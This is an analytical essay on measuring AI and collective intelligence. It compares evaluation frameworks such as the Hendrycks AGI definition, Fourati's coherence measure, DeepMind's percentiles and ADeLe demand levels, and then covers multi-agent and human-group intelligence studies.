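If 3 of 15 language models answer a question correctly, the question looks hard. If 15 newer models all get it right a year later, 18 of 30 have succeeded and the same question looks fairly easy. The older models also rank lower, although their abilities haven't changed. Norms for people stay useful for years because human populations change slowly.

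The general factor *g* also depends on a population. Machines need not have a general factor, since an engineer can improve one ability without improving the others. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues found in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) that a language model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while training it to reason step by step improved its logic even when it was small. A small reasoning model can therefore be good at logic but know relatively little.

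A general factor could still appear among language models, because a bigger budget tends to improve many abilities at once. But it would describe only the models in the sample. Zhou and colleagues note that the factors researchers found in language models changed within a few months as new models came out.

### Difficulty calculated from theory

The C-test and the adaptive test of 2010 avoid the problem, because their calculated difficulty is the same whoever takes the test. The small program that beat people at letter series exposed one weakness of this method. Another weakness is that the method can calculate difficulty for only some kinds of question.

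*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes a biology question about the final electron acceptor in cellular respiration. The answer is oxygen, and a program that prints "oxygen" is very short. If difficulty is the length of the shortest program that does the task, as in Hernández-Orallo's later scoring method, this question is about as easy as asking for the capital of France, even though far fewer people could answer the biology question.

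Calculated difficulty works best when the task itself contains everything the subject needs, as in a letter series or a game. Many exams that researchers give to language models require outside knowledge, and for these the shortest program is almost no help in judging how hard a question is.

### A battery of tests for educated adults

Hendrycks and colleagues keep people as the standard. In October 2025 they defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's test results vary together. The model has *g* at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

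Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten components, each worth 10% of the total. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

| Component | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, English usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
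| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
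| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. Its total score is out of date, since the strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-5.

The definition describes tasks but has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can assess a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Developers therefore can't train a model on the exact test, but two assessors who choose different questions may reach different totals.

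This test has no norm group. It uses people as a reference only in choosing the abilities and setting the standard for each one. The choice of abilities has a hidden bias, because the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model comes from differences between people. An ability that nearly all adults have to the same degree would leave little trace in the data, however important it was, yet machines might differ enormously in it. The equal weights are also a choice, made to favour breadth, and different weights would change the totals.

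### What an average can hide

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging. An average lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another, so a system that can't store any memories can appear more than halfway to general intelligence. Fourati argues that the weakest ability can limit the whole system because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning, for example, needs working memory.

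Fourati replaces the average with a family of means. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, where the formula needs a separate definition, it is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati's final measure is the average of M(p) over all p from −1 to 1.

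| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, one point higher than Hendrycks and colleagues do.

The objection is sound, but the new numbers depend on how zeros are handled. A single score of 0 would make the geometric mean 0, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's memory storage score then counts as about a millionth of full marks. If it counted as 1% instead, which no test of this kind could distinguish from 0, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% and its final measure about 36%. Because the measure changes this much with an arbitrary floor, it is better for showing that a profile is uneven than for showing how far a system is from AGI.

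Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to the scores of about 18% and 10% that two versions of the model got on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. This is weak support because the percentages come from different tests with no common unit, and they would not have been close if the puzzles had been harder or easier.

### Percentiles among adults

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published its own framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

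Their procedure has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no system has trained on them, and an independent party should check them.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

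The result is a profile of ten percentiles rather than a total score. A system might be in the 95th percentile for memory and the 20th for social cognition. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties would do well in many real situations. They recommend measuring speed separately because it depends partly on hardware.

They illustrate the procedure only with imaginary systems, so it has produced no scores for real models. They also think that several faculties lack good tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind therefore offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

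Shane Legg, who co-wrote the framework, defined intelligence in 2007 with a formula that did not mention people. The change to comparing systems with people makes sense because DeepMind is asking whether a system has reached human-level ability, and a percentile answers that directly.

But two systems that both beat everyone in a sample of 1,000 people get the same percentile, even if one is far better than the other. This conflicts with the 2010 requirement that a test should still compare systems beyond human ability. The percentile also depends on who is in the sample. Including people who left school at 14 would raise many systems' scores.

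### Rating what each question demands

Zhou and colleagues, a group that includes Hernández-Orallo, start with the questions. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of demand from 0 (none) to 5 or more, with three example questions per level. This is the work behind his recent article in *Nature*. The rubrics fall into these groups:

- **Thinking (11 rubrics):** attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, forming concepts, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one doesn't know, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and spatial reasoning.
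- **Knowledge (5 rubrics):** natural sciences, social sciences, applied sciences, formal sciences such as mathematics, and everyday life.
- **Other sources of difficulty (2 rubrics):** how unusual the question is, and how long it would take a competent person.

In a well-known test of social understanding, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the subject has to say where Sally will look for it. The task might be rated level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

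The rubric for length is there because a longer question can be harder without demanding more ability. If a subject gets simple additions right 95% of the time, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. Zhou and colleagues separately calculate the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

The ADeLe battery consists of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each question. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and agreed on a level for each. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at about 0.86 on average.

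The researchers then tested 15 models, from the small Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences. To stop other demands from interfering, the researchers measured each ability using only questions on which no other demand was higher.

An ability score, unlike an average, should stay the same when the mix of questions changes. Llama answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating each level 5 question 500 times would lower its average to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that a single model can score above 90% on an easy "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a harder one, so neither average is a good measure of what the model can do.

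The ratings also show what benchmarks measure. A Chinese civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also demanded many other abilities, and several benchmarks of reasoning about time contained few hard questions. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the rubrics to choose smaller sets of questions, so that testing costs less.

### How well the ratings predict success

If the scales capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor for each model, using only the 18 ratings and the measure of guessing. They compared it with a predictor based on the words in each question and with a language model trained to predict success from the full text.

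They measured accuracy with a number called AUROC. Take one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave the first a higher probability of success, so blind guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the better ones:

| What the predictor faced | Demand ratings | Words in the question | Trained language model |
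|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings help most when the questions are least familiar, which is when a prediction is most useful. The predictor based on them also took only 4 seconds to train for each model, compared with 300 hours for the language model. But it did worse on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models. For o1, its score fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

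Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will succeed on new tasks. In the 2025 paper, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which is not the share of correct predictions. Even a true 88% would be less impressive than it sounds. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time.

The battery also has too few very hard questions, although the scale itself has no upper limit. The best models of 2025 often succeeded even at level 5, so their ability estimates were partly extrapolated beyond the data. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10, which would leave the existing ratings unchanged. Newer models make this extension urgent.

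### Tying the levels to the world's population

A level 4 in logic and a level 4 in attention need not be equally hard. Romero and colleagues, again including Hernández-Orallo, try to make the levels comparable by linking them to the share of the world's population that would succeed. Zhou and colleagues had assumed roughly a tenfold drop with each level:

| Level | Share of the world's population that succeeds |
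|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10% to 100% |
| 1 to 2 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 to 3 | 0.1% to 1% |

The 10 here is the base of the scale. To find out whether 10 is the right base for each ability, Romero and colleagues collected questions with known human success rates, including school tests from many countries, public reasoning tests and a test taken by 168,415 British adults.

None of these samples represents the whole world, so they asked language models to extrapolate from them. In one example, 19% of the 15-year-olds in an international test could calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. They asked the models to estimate what percentage of all living people would succeed, taking into account factors such as age, schooling, health and forgetting.

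The researchers could check this method only where they already knew the full sample's success rate. They gave the language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger people, and asked for the rate of the full sample. On the public reasoning tests, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 when the subgroup's own rate was used as the estimate.

On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points, while the unadjusted rates were off by 13. The estimates had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted rates, so adjusting with language models mostly made the results worse. The models did better for countries such as the United States and Australia than for Singapore, Korea or Egypt, where the correlation was close to 0. This is a serious weakness because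 the method is meant to estimate what people across the whole world can do.

The fitted bases differed a great deal:

| Ability or demand | Fitted base | Drop in success over two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task | 32 | About 1,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | About 300 times |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | About 45 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 26 times |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | About 3 times |
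| Comprehension | 1.6 | About 2.6 times |

If these figures are roughly right, the same number on two of the original scales can mean very different things. Romero and colleagues conclude that, measured against people, current AI is stronger in knowledge than in other abilities. The exact bases are less reliable. For modelling other minds, the questions became easier as the level rose, probably because there were too few of them. Level 5 is also hard to check, since with a base of 10 only about one person in 100,000 would succeed, or about two in the sample of 168,415 adults.

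Romero and colleagues deny that using people to set the units is circular. They compare it to basing a unit of length on the average human foot, a unit that can then be used to measure tables as well as feet. I find this convincing as a defence of the principle, but in this case nobody has measured the human average. Language models estimated it, from data that came mostly from English speakers.

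### Two systems with the same average

An invented example shows how the approaches differ. Two systems each take a test of knowledge and a test of quantitative reasoning. Each test has the same number of questions at each level from 1 to 5. A system always solves questions below its level, solves half of those exactly at its level, and fails the rest.

System A has level 3.5 in both knowledge and reasoning, so it solves everything up to level 3 and scores 60% on both tests. System B has level 5 in knowledge and level 2 in reasoning, so it scores 90% and 30%. Both systems average 60%. Suppose also that adults average 50% on the knowledge test and 70% on the reasoning test, with scores on a bell curve and a standard deviation of 20 points.

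| Approach | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated difficulty (reasoning only) | Higher | Lower |
| Equal-weight average, as in Hendrycks and colleagues | 60% | 60% |
| Fourati's measure | 60% | 52% |
| Percentiles for knowledge and reasoning, as in Burnell and colleagues | 69th and 31st | 98th and 2nd |
| Demand levels for knowledge and reasoning, as in Zhou and colleagues | 3.5 and 3.5 | 5 and 2 |

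The average doesn't show the difference between A and B. Fourati's measure shows that B is less balanced, but not where B is weak. The percentiles show this, and also that A is below the human average in reasoning, which the demand levels alone can't show.

Only the demand levels let us directly predict how A and B will do on a new task. If the task needs level 4 knowledge and level 1 reasoning, B should succeed and A should fail, and the reverse should hold if it needs level 1 knowledge and level 3 reasoning.

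The levels also remain valid when the test changes. If the examiner kept only the level 5 knowledge questions, A would score 0% on knowledge and B 50%. Their averages would be 30% and 40%, so B would then look better, although neither system had changed.

A leads B by 1.5 levels in reasoning, and B leads A by 1.5 levels in knowledge. With the bases that Romero and colleagues found, B's lead means much more. When questions get 1.5 levels harder, the number of people who succeed falls by a factor of about 11 in knowledge, but only about 2.3 in quantitative reasoning.

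The demand levels are the most useful of these results for a buyer choosing a system for a particular job. The percentiles are easier to understand and involve fewer assumptions when the question is whether machines have caught up with people, as long as the human sample is good.

### What remains of the 2010 test

Hernández-Orallo's work on general scales keeps two ideas from the test that he and Dowe designed in 2010. An item's difficulty doesn't depend on who else has taken the test, so adding new models can't change an old model's score. The scales are also meant for more than one kind of subject. Zhou and colleagues chose abilities that make sense for both people and machines, and Romero and colleagues use the same rubrics for questions that people answered.

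The questions now come from published benchmarks instead of randomly generated environments, and the result is 18 numbers instead of a single score. Separate numbers suit machines better because their abilities can develop very unevenly. The program that passed IQ tests would have had a respectable level in finding patterns but levels near 0 in most other abilities, which would have shown that it was unlike an average person.

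The definition of difficulty is also no longer mathematical. In 2010 a task's difficulty depended on the length and response time of a program, but now it depends on a language model's reading of a written description. A different language model might give different levels, a problem much like the choice of reference machine. However, a language model can judge a history question, which has no useful measure of complexity.

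The range of test-takers has also narrowed. Zhou and colleagues tested only language models, with written questions, and they note that the rubrics don't yet cover navigation, robots or systems that work with images. A chimpanzee could at least have pressed the buttons in the 2010 test, but it can't answer written questions.

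## Measuring groups of agents

The demand scales rate written questions that one model answers alone. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also wanted to test swarms, crowds and teams. The work on groups began with a fault in their test of individuals, the anYnt trials, in which the only other agents, Good and Evil, did not react to the subject.

Random environments rarely contain other intelligent agents. A program that describes a world with such an agent has to be long, so on most reference machines the universal distribution gives these worlds a weight close to 0. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, compare testing agents in random environments to evaluating them for Mars. They cite a study in which chimpanzees and human children had similar skills with space, quantities and causes, but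 the children had better social skills, a difference that a test without other agents would miss.

### The Darwin-Wallace distribution

Their solution was to draw environments that already contain agents, and to favour agents that have done well in company. They called it the Darwin-Wallace distribution, after the two founders of the theory of natural selection. It works as follows:

1. Draw an environment with room for m agents, giving each environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)).
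2. Draw m agents in the same way, so that simple programs are the most likely. All agents have the same possible actions and observations.
3. Let them interact, and keep track of each agent's average reward so far, R, which lies between −1 and 1.
4. After each step, remove each agent with probability δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where δ and ε are small constants, and put a new agent in its place.
5. With a small probability c, replace the environment but keep the agents.

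At the start, the weight of a scene is the product of the weights of its parts, so an environment of 10 bits with agents of 5 and 8 bits has a weight of 2^(−23). With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always earns 1 has a 1% chance of removal at each step and lasts about 100 steps on average. One that always earns −1 has an 11% chance and lasts about nine. The longer the process runs, the more likely capable agents become, just as mammals are more likely on earth now than in the Precambrian. Replacing the environment from time to time stops agents from surviving through a habit that works in only one environment.

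The process has no reproduction or mutation, so a capable agent has to appear complete in a single draw. If its program is 1,000 bits long, the chance is about 2^(−1,000) per draw. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that nobody could run this process, and propose building the test in rounds instead. Examiners would test some existing agents, certify the best, and place these in the environments of the next round. The test could then keep getting harder beyond human ability, because the other agents in the environments would improve along with the subjects. An able agent might do badly among weak ones, so examiners would sometimes let rejected agents back in at a higher round.

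This loses part of the appeal of calculated difficulty. The difficulty of a social task depends on who else is present, as the difficulty of a chess game depends on the opponent, so the examiner needs to know the opponents' ability before measuring the subject's. The 2010 test avoided reference populations. This one uses a population, but generates it from a formula instead of taking it from a particular species. The designer still has to choose the number of agents, the number of steps, the constants, a reference machine for environments and another for agents, and each combination defines intelligence differently.

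Other agents also limit what any subject can predict, in a way that a letter series does not. Suppose a predator tries to guess where its prey will go, and the prey tries to guess where the predator expects it to go. The better predictor will usually win. But if both can learn any behaviour that a program can produce, each has to work out a choice that depends on the other's, and they may never decide.

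### Adding company to the old test

Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, tried the simplest version of the idea by putting several programs at once into the anYnt network of cells. They used 100 environments of nine cells. Three of the programs could learn, namely Q-learning and its relatives SARSA and QV-learning. The others were the random program, the follower and the oracle from the earlier trials. Agents that met in a cell split the reward there. In some runs the agents also pooled all their rewards and each received the average.

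| Agents present | Who gets the reward | Steps | Result for the learning programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner | The learner | 10,000 | Close to 0.5 |
| All six programs | Each agent keeps its own | 10,000 | About as bad as the random program |
| Three learners and the random program | Each agent keeps its own | 10,000 | Below 0.02 |
| Three learners | Each agent keeps its own | 100,000 | Near 0.2 for two, about 0.1 for QV-learning |
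| Three learners | All share equally | 100,000 | Slightly better on average; SARSA gained most |
| Two Q-learning against two SARSA | Each pair shares | 100,000 | About 0.13 for one member of each pair, near 0 for the other |

The learners' performance collapsed mainly because their tables became too large. A learner on its own faces at most 648 arrangements of agents in the cells, and each extra agent multiplies that number by nine. With three learners and a random program, there are up to about 470,000 arrangements, and a learner can meet at most about 2% of them in 10,000 steps.

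Sharing rewards made learning harder in another way. If four agents share and one of them finds Good, it receives a quarter of the reward. If another agent runs into Evil at the same moment, the one that found Good may receive nothing. The same correct move therefore brings different rewards at different times, for reasons the agent can't control. With the random program present, the agents did worse when they shared rewards than when they competed.

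The researchers listed the better result of each pair first and the worse second, so some gap between team members would appear even if the agents were identical, although 0.13 against nearly 0 is a large gap. The random program's average, previously 0, fell slightly below 0 because the other agents took most of the positive rewards. The environments were therefore no longer balanced in the sense used in 2010.

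Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that adding even unintelligent agents makes an environment much harder, so a social test may not need sophisticated opponents. They guessed that people would cope where the learners did badly, which would separate the two as the first trial had not, but they did not test any people. Their experiment is better evidence about difficulty than about social intelligence, because a learner that left the random program out of its table would have done much better without understanding anything about other agents. *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2015) later set out properties for judging whether a testbed is suitable for measuring social intelligence.

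### Scoring a group as one subject

All these experiments tested individuals, but Nader Chmait, a doctoral student of Dowe's at Monash, scored the group instead. Chmait, Dowe and colleagues describe the main experiments in *Factors of Collective Intelligence* (2016).

Their agents move on a grid whose opposite edges join, so an agent that leaves on the right comes back on the left. Good and Evil move across the grid in repeating patterns. An agent earns 1 in the same cell as Good and 1/2 in an adjacent cell, and it loses the same amounts for being in or next to Evil's cell. Each agent sees only its own cell and the eight around it. The anYnt team had rejected grids as unfair to some subjects, but the unfairness matters less when all the subjects are programs.

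The simplest agents, called local search agents, move to the best cell they can see, or at random if all look the same. Chmait and colleagues gave groups of ten such agents one of four ways to cooperate:

- **Traces:** agents leave false rewards in nearby cells, which tell others where the real ones are but don't count towards the score. Ants do something similar with scent.
- **A leader:** at each step, the agent that sees the highest reward chooses a cell for everyone to approach.
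- **Pooling:** all agents combine what they see into one picture, and each acts on it.
- **Imitation:** an oracle that knows Good's next move joins the group, and agents follow it whenever it is next to them. The oracle's own rewards don't count.

Learning programs cooperated by filling in one shared table. The group's score is the average reward per member per step. Each figure below comes from 1,000 runs of 50 steps. The grid sizes are those that match the published measure of uncertainty, the logarithm of the number of ways to place Good and Evil on the grid. A 10 × 10 grid allows 100 × 99 = 9,900 placements, or about 13.3 bits.

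| Subject | 10 × 10 grid | 20 × 20 grid | 30 × 30 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local search agent alone | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Ten, with traces | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Ten, with a leader | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Ten, pooling what they see | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Ten, imitating an oracle | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| SARSA agent alone | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Ten SARSA agents, one table | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
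| Oracle alone | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Every group beat the same agents working alone, but the margin varied widely. Pooling raised the score about 14% on the small grid and fivefold on the largest, where a lone agent seldom finds Good. The oracle helped most on the small grid. On a large grid, agents rarely come close enough to the oracle to follow it, and ten ordinary agents that communicate do better than ten that rely on it.

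No group came near the oracle's score. The groups gained by finding Good sooner. When Chmait and colleagues started every agent next to Good, so that it only had to follow Good's pattern, groups of local search agents scored no better than single ones. Learners with a shared table still did better than lone learners, and complex patterns lowered their scores less.

The researchers tested groups of 5 to 70 agents. Larger groups scored higher, but most of the improvement came from the first additions. The scores of imitating groups hardly changed with size, since the oracle already supplied the information. These groups scored higher than groups with a leader at five agents, but lower at ten or more.

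Performance also depended on how the group was organised. A flat group, in which every agent shares with every other, did best, but it needs n(n − 1)/2 connections for n agents, or 2,415 for 70. Dividing the agents into four subgroups lowered performance somewhat, but by less as the group grew. In a hierarchy, information flowed only upwards, so the agent at the top scored well and the bottom half of the group worked alone. When a single agent gave all the orders without using what the others saw, the group did about as well as agents working alone.

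The ranking also changed with the number of steps. On the 20 × 20 grid, groups that followed a leader outscored imitating groups for roughly the first 300 steps, and then the imitating groups overtook them. Chmait and colleagues also report that on the 10 × 10 grid, local search groups beat the SARSA group after 50 steps and lost to it after 300. The claim about 50 steps is doubtful, because their own scores at that point put SARSA ahead, at 0.45 against at most 0.40 for groups without an oracle.

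The researchers fairly describe the test as an accurate measure of performance on a class of search and prediction problems, and don't claim that it measures general intelligence. Chmait (2017), in the thesis *Understanding Collective Intelligence in Agent-Based Systems*, adds that test scores don't reliably predict how an agent will do at a different difficulty, and proposes a mathematical model to predict this.

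### Seeing more or saying more

*Observation, Communication and Intelligence in Agent-Based Systems* (Chmait et al., 2015) compares improving a weak group of agents by letting its members observe farther with letting them communicate farther. Chmait and colleagues tested a group of 20 agents for 200 steps at each combination of 24 observation ranges and 24 communication ranges.

When agents told each other directly what they saw, the score of those with the shortest sight rose from 0.09 to 0.35 as their communication range grew to the maximum. With an expert to imitate, it rose from 0.13 to 0.80. With traces, a wider spread did not always help. At one short range of sight, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.21 as the traces spread further, then fell back to 0.11 as they spread across most of the world, because false rewards found almost everywhere no longer show agents where to go.

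The researchers took pairs of unequal ranges and tested whether it was better to use the longer one for communication or observation. Communication was the better choice in 272 of 276 pairs when agents talked directly and in 274 when they imitated each other, but in only 11 when they left traces. So the better range for an engineer to extend depends on how the agents communicate. It also depends on the number of agents, 20 in this test, because a message can replace an agent's own observation only if another agent is in the right place to see what it needs. The researchers found that communication often mattered more in larger groups.

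These results come from tests in which agents communicated without using time or computing power and never misunderstood one another. This simplification is harmless for programs on a simulated grid, but few real groups communicate this way.

### Do human groups have a general ability?

Psychologists instead studied groups with the method that had produced the general factor *g* in individuals. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) published *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* in *Science*. In their first study, 40 groups of three people worked together for up to five hours. They thought of uses for a brick, solved Raven's matrices, judged a moral problem, planned a shopping trip with one car and typed a difficult text into a shared document. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people.

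Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor, called *c*, accounted for about 43% of the variation. That figure mostly follows from the modest average correlation between tasks, which was 0.28 in the first study. If five tasks all correlate equally at r, the first factor accounts for (1 + 4r)/5 of the variation, which is 42% when r = 0.28. Five unrelated tasks would give 20%, or somewhat more by chance in a small sample.

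The factor correlated only weakly with a group's average IQ (0.15) and highest IQ (0.19). It rose with the members' skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and with how evenly they took turns to speak. Groups with a larger share of women also scored higher, which the members' skill at reading emotions explained. The factor also predicted how well groups played checkers against a computer (0.52) and, in the second study, how well they did on an architectural design task (0.28).

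Woolley's team later pooled 22 of its studies, covering 1,356 groups, and found nearly the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.27 and a factor that explained 44% of the variation. Independent researchers have had less success reproducing this pattern. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) review their work in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*. One reanalysis of six studies found that *c* explained little of the variation. Another team could not find a dominant factor in groups that communicated by text. A third found that the members' own intelligence explained much of the difference between groups, while turn-taking, emotional sensitivity and the share of women explained none of it.

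Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. A comparison of 21 experiments found a single factor for well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles with one right answer, but several factors for open-ended tasks, such as negotiating or planning. This would be a problem for the original claim, which was about a wide variety of tasks.

In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) gave 29 groups of students five tasks taken from tests of individual intelligence. Two factors fitted the results better than one. The first covered brainstorming, matrices and memory, and the second covered two vocabulary tests. This matches an old distinction between fluid intelligence (solving new problems) and crystallised intelligence (using acquired knowledge). None of Woolley's three predictors was significantly related to the scores.

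This is weak evidence for two factors. Both models fitted poorly by the usual standards, and a study of 29 groups will usually miss a correlation of 0.27. Including two vocabulary tests also makes a vocabulary factor likely. The group scores correlated with the grades that members received for group assignments (0.47), but individual IQ correlated with them almost as strongly (0.40), and each result came from 30 students or fewer.

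*g versus c*, an earlier meta-analysis by Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), gives the best single figure for how useful *c* is. Across 857 groups, *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on other group tasks, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. This correlation is interesting to psychologists but too weak to use for choosing a team.

Chmait and colleagues present their results as adding to this work on human groups, but they studied a different question. *Collective intelligence in teams* (2022) distinguishes whether groups that do well on one task also do well on others (the *c*-factor) from whether a group does better than its members would alone (synergy). Chmait's agents showed synergy on one family of tasks but were not tested on a second, so the results are not evidence of a general group ability. Such a factor would also depend on the sample of groups, as *g* depends on the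 sample of people.

### Teams of language models

Developers now routinely have several copies of a language model work on one job, and a team often beats a single copy simply because it uses more computing power. Kim and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by giving single agents and teams the same tools and the same budget of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 configurations, using models from three companies.

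| Kind of task | Best or typical team result, relative to one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, which splits into separate questions | 81% better with a coordinator |
| Searching the web | 9% better when agents talked to each other; 0.2% better with a coordinator |
| Planning a chain of steps in a game, each depending on the last | 39% to 70% worse for every kind of team |

The same team can therefore be much better or much worse than one agent, depending on whether the work can be divided. This fits Chmait's grids, where groups did better by searching in several places at once. Unlike in those grids, however, these messages use up tokens that the agents could have used on the problem, and in a chain of dependent steps the messages help little.

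Kim and colleagues also found that teams brought little or no benefit once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a task set. Agents that worked separately and unchecked multiplied errors by about 17, compared with about 4 for agents with a coordinator. The models they tested date from 2025, and single models have improved a great deal since. If the 45% threshold still holds, teams should by now have lost their advantage on many of the older tasks but kept it on harder ones, though confirming this would need a new experiment.

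A fixed budget is the right comparison for testing whether cooperation itself helps, but it is less relevant to a laboratory that has more computing power than one agent can use in the time available. A team can finish a divisible job sooner than a single agent with the same number of tokens, because a single agent has to work through its steps one after another. The examiner should report the time as well, for the same reason that the 2010 test came in a timed and an untimed version.

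### Total, average or best member

Chmait's average per member is one of several possible scores. Adding up the members' rewards would favour larger groups. On the 30 × 30 grid, 20 agents that ignored each other scored 0.04 each, but their total would be 0.85, more than the oracle's 0.71. The average removes this effect but treats every member as equally important. In the hierarchy, the agent at the top did well because the others reported to it, and their low scores pulled the average down. If the group's purpose was to get one agent to Good, the best member's score would be fairer. However, the best score also tends to rise by luck as the group grows, so the examiner would have to choose before the test which member's score counts.

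Many groups produce a single result, such as a report, a proof or a decision, so there are no individual scores to average. The examiner can score that result and state separately how many members worked on it and how much computing power they used.

### Who receives the reward

In the 2012 experiments, agents in the same cell split the reward, while in the 2016 experiments each agent earned the full amount for its position. The first rule makes agents compete for space, and the second lets ten agents crowd around Good without reducing each other's rewards. A group can therefore look more cooperative on one test than on another just because the scoring rules differ.

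Treating a group strictly as one subject would require the environment to give it a single reward and leave the members to divide it. This fits the formal definition of a subject, which requires only a function from histories to actions. But it makes learning much harder, because the members can infer very little from a single reward about which of their moves was good. On Chmait's grid each agent has nine possible moves, so a group of ten has 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible joint moves at each step. Examiners could test a group with a single reward and with individual rewards and report both scores, since a group that succeeds only with individual rewards depends on the examiner for part of its organisation.

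### Fixed or changing members

Woolley's groups stayed together for the whole session, but an ant colony or a crowdsourcing platform constantly replaces its members, and the Darwin-Wallace process removes agents by design. If half of a platform's workers leave between two tests and its score rises, the platform may have learned something or recruited better people.

An examiner can define the group being tested by its rule of membership, for example "whoever accepts the job at this price" on a job platform. The score then applies to the platform, and changes in its workforce are part of what the test measures. For a human team, the examiner should instead specify the members, because an employer usually wants to know about those particular people. To find out how much the score depends on the members, an examiner can test several groups formed by the same rule and compare their scores.

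### Thousands of agents on one problem

Someone could describe thousands of copies of a model equally well as a group of agents or as one program that runs many processes. The definition of a subject favours neither description, so the examiner has to draw a boundary around the subject and publish it. A reasonable boundary includes everything that affects the answer: the models, the software that divides the work, any person who steers it, and any program that checks the results.

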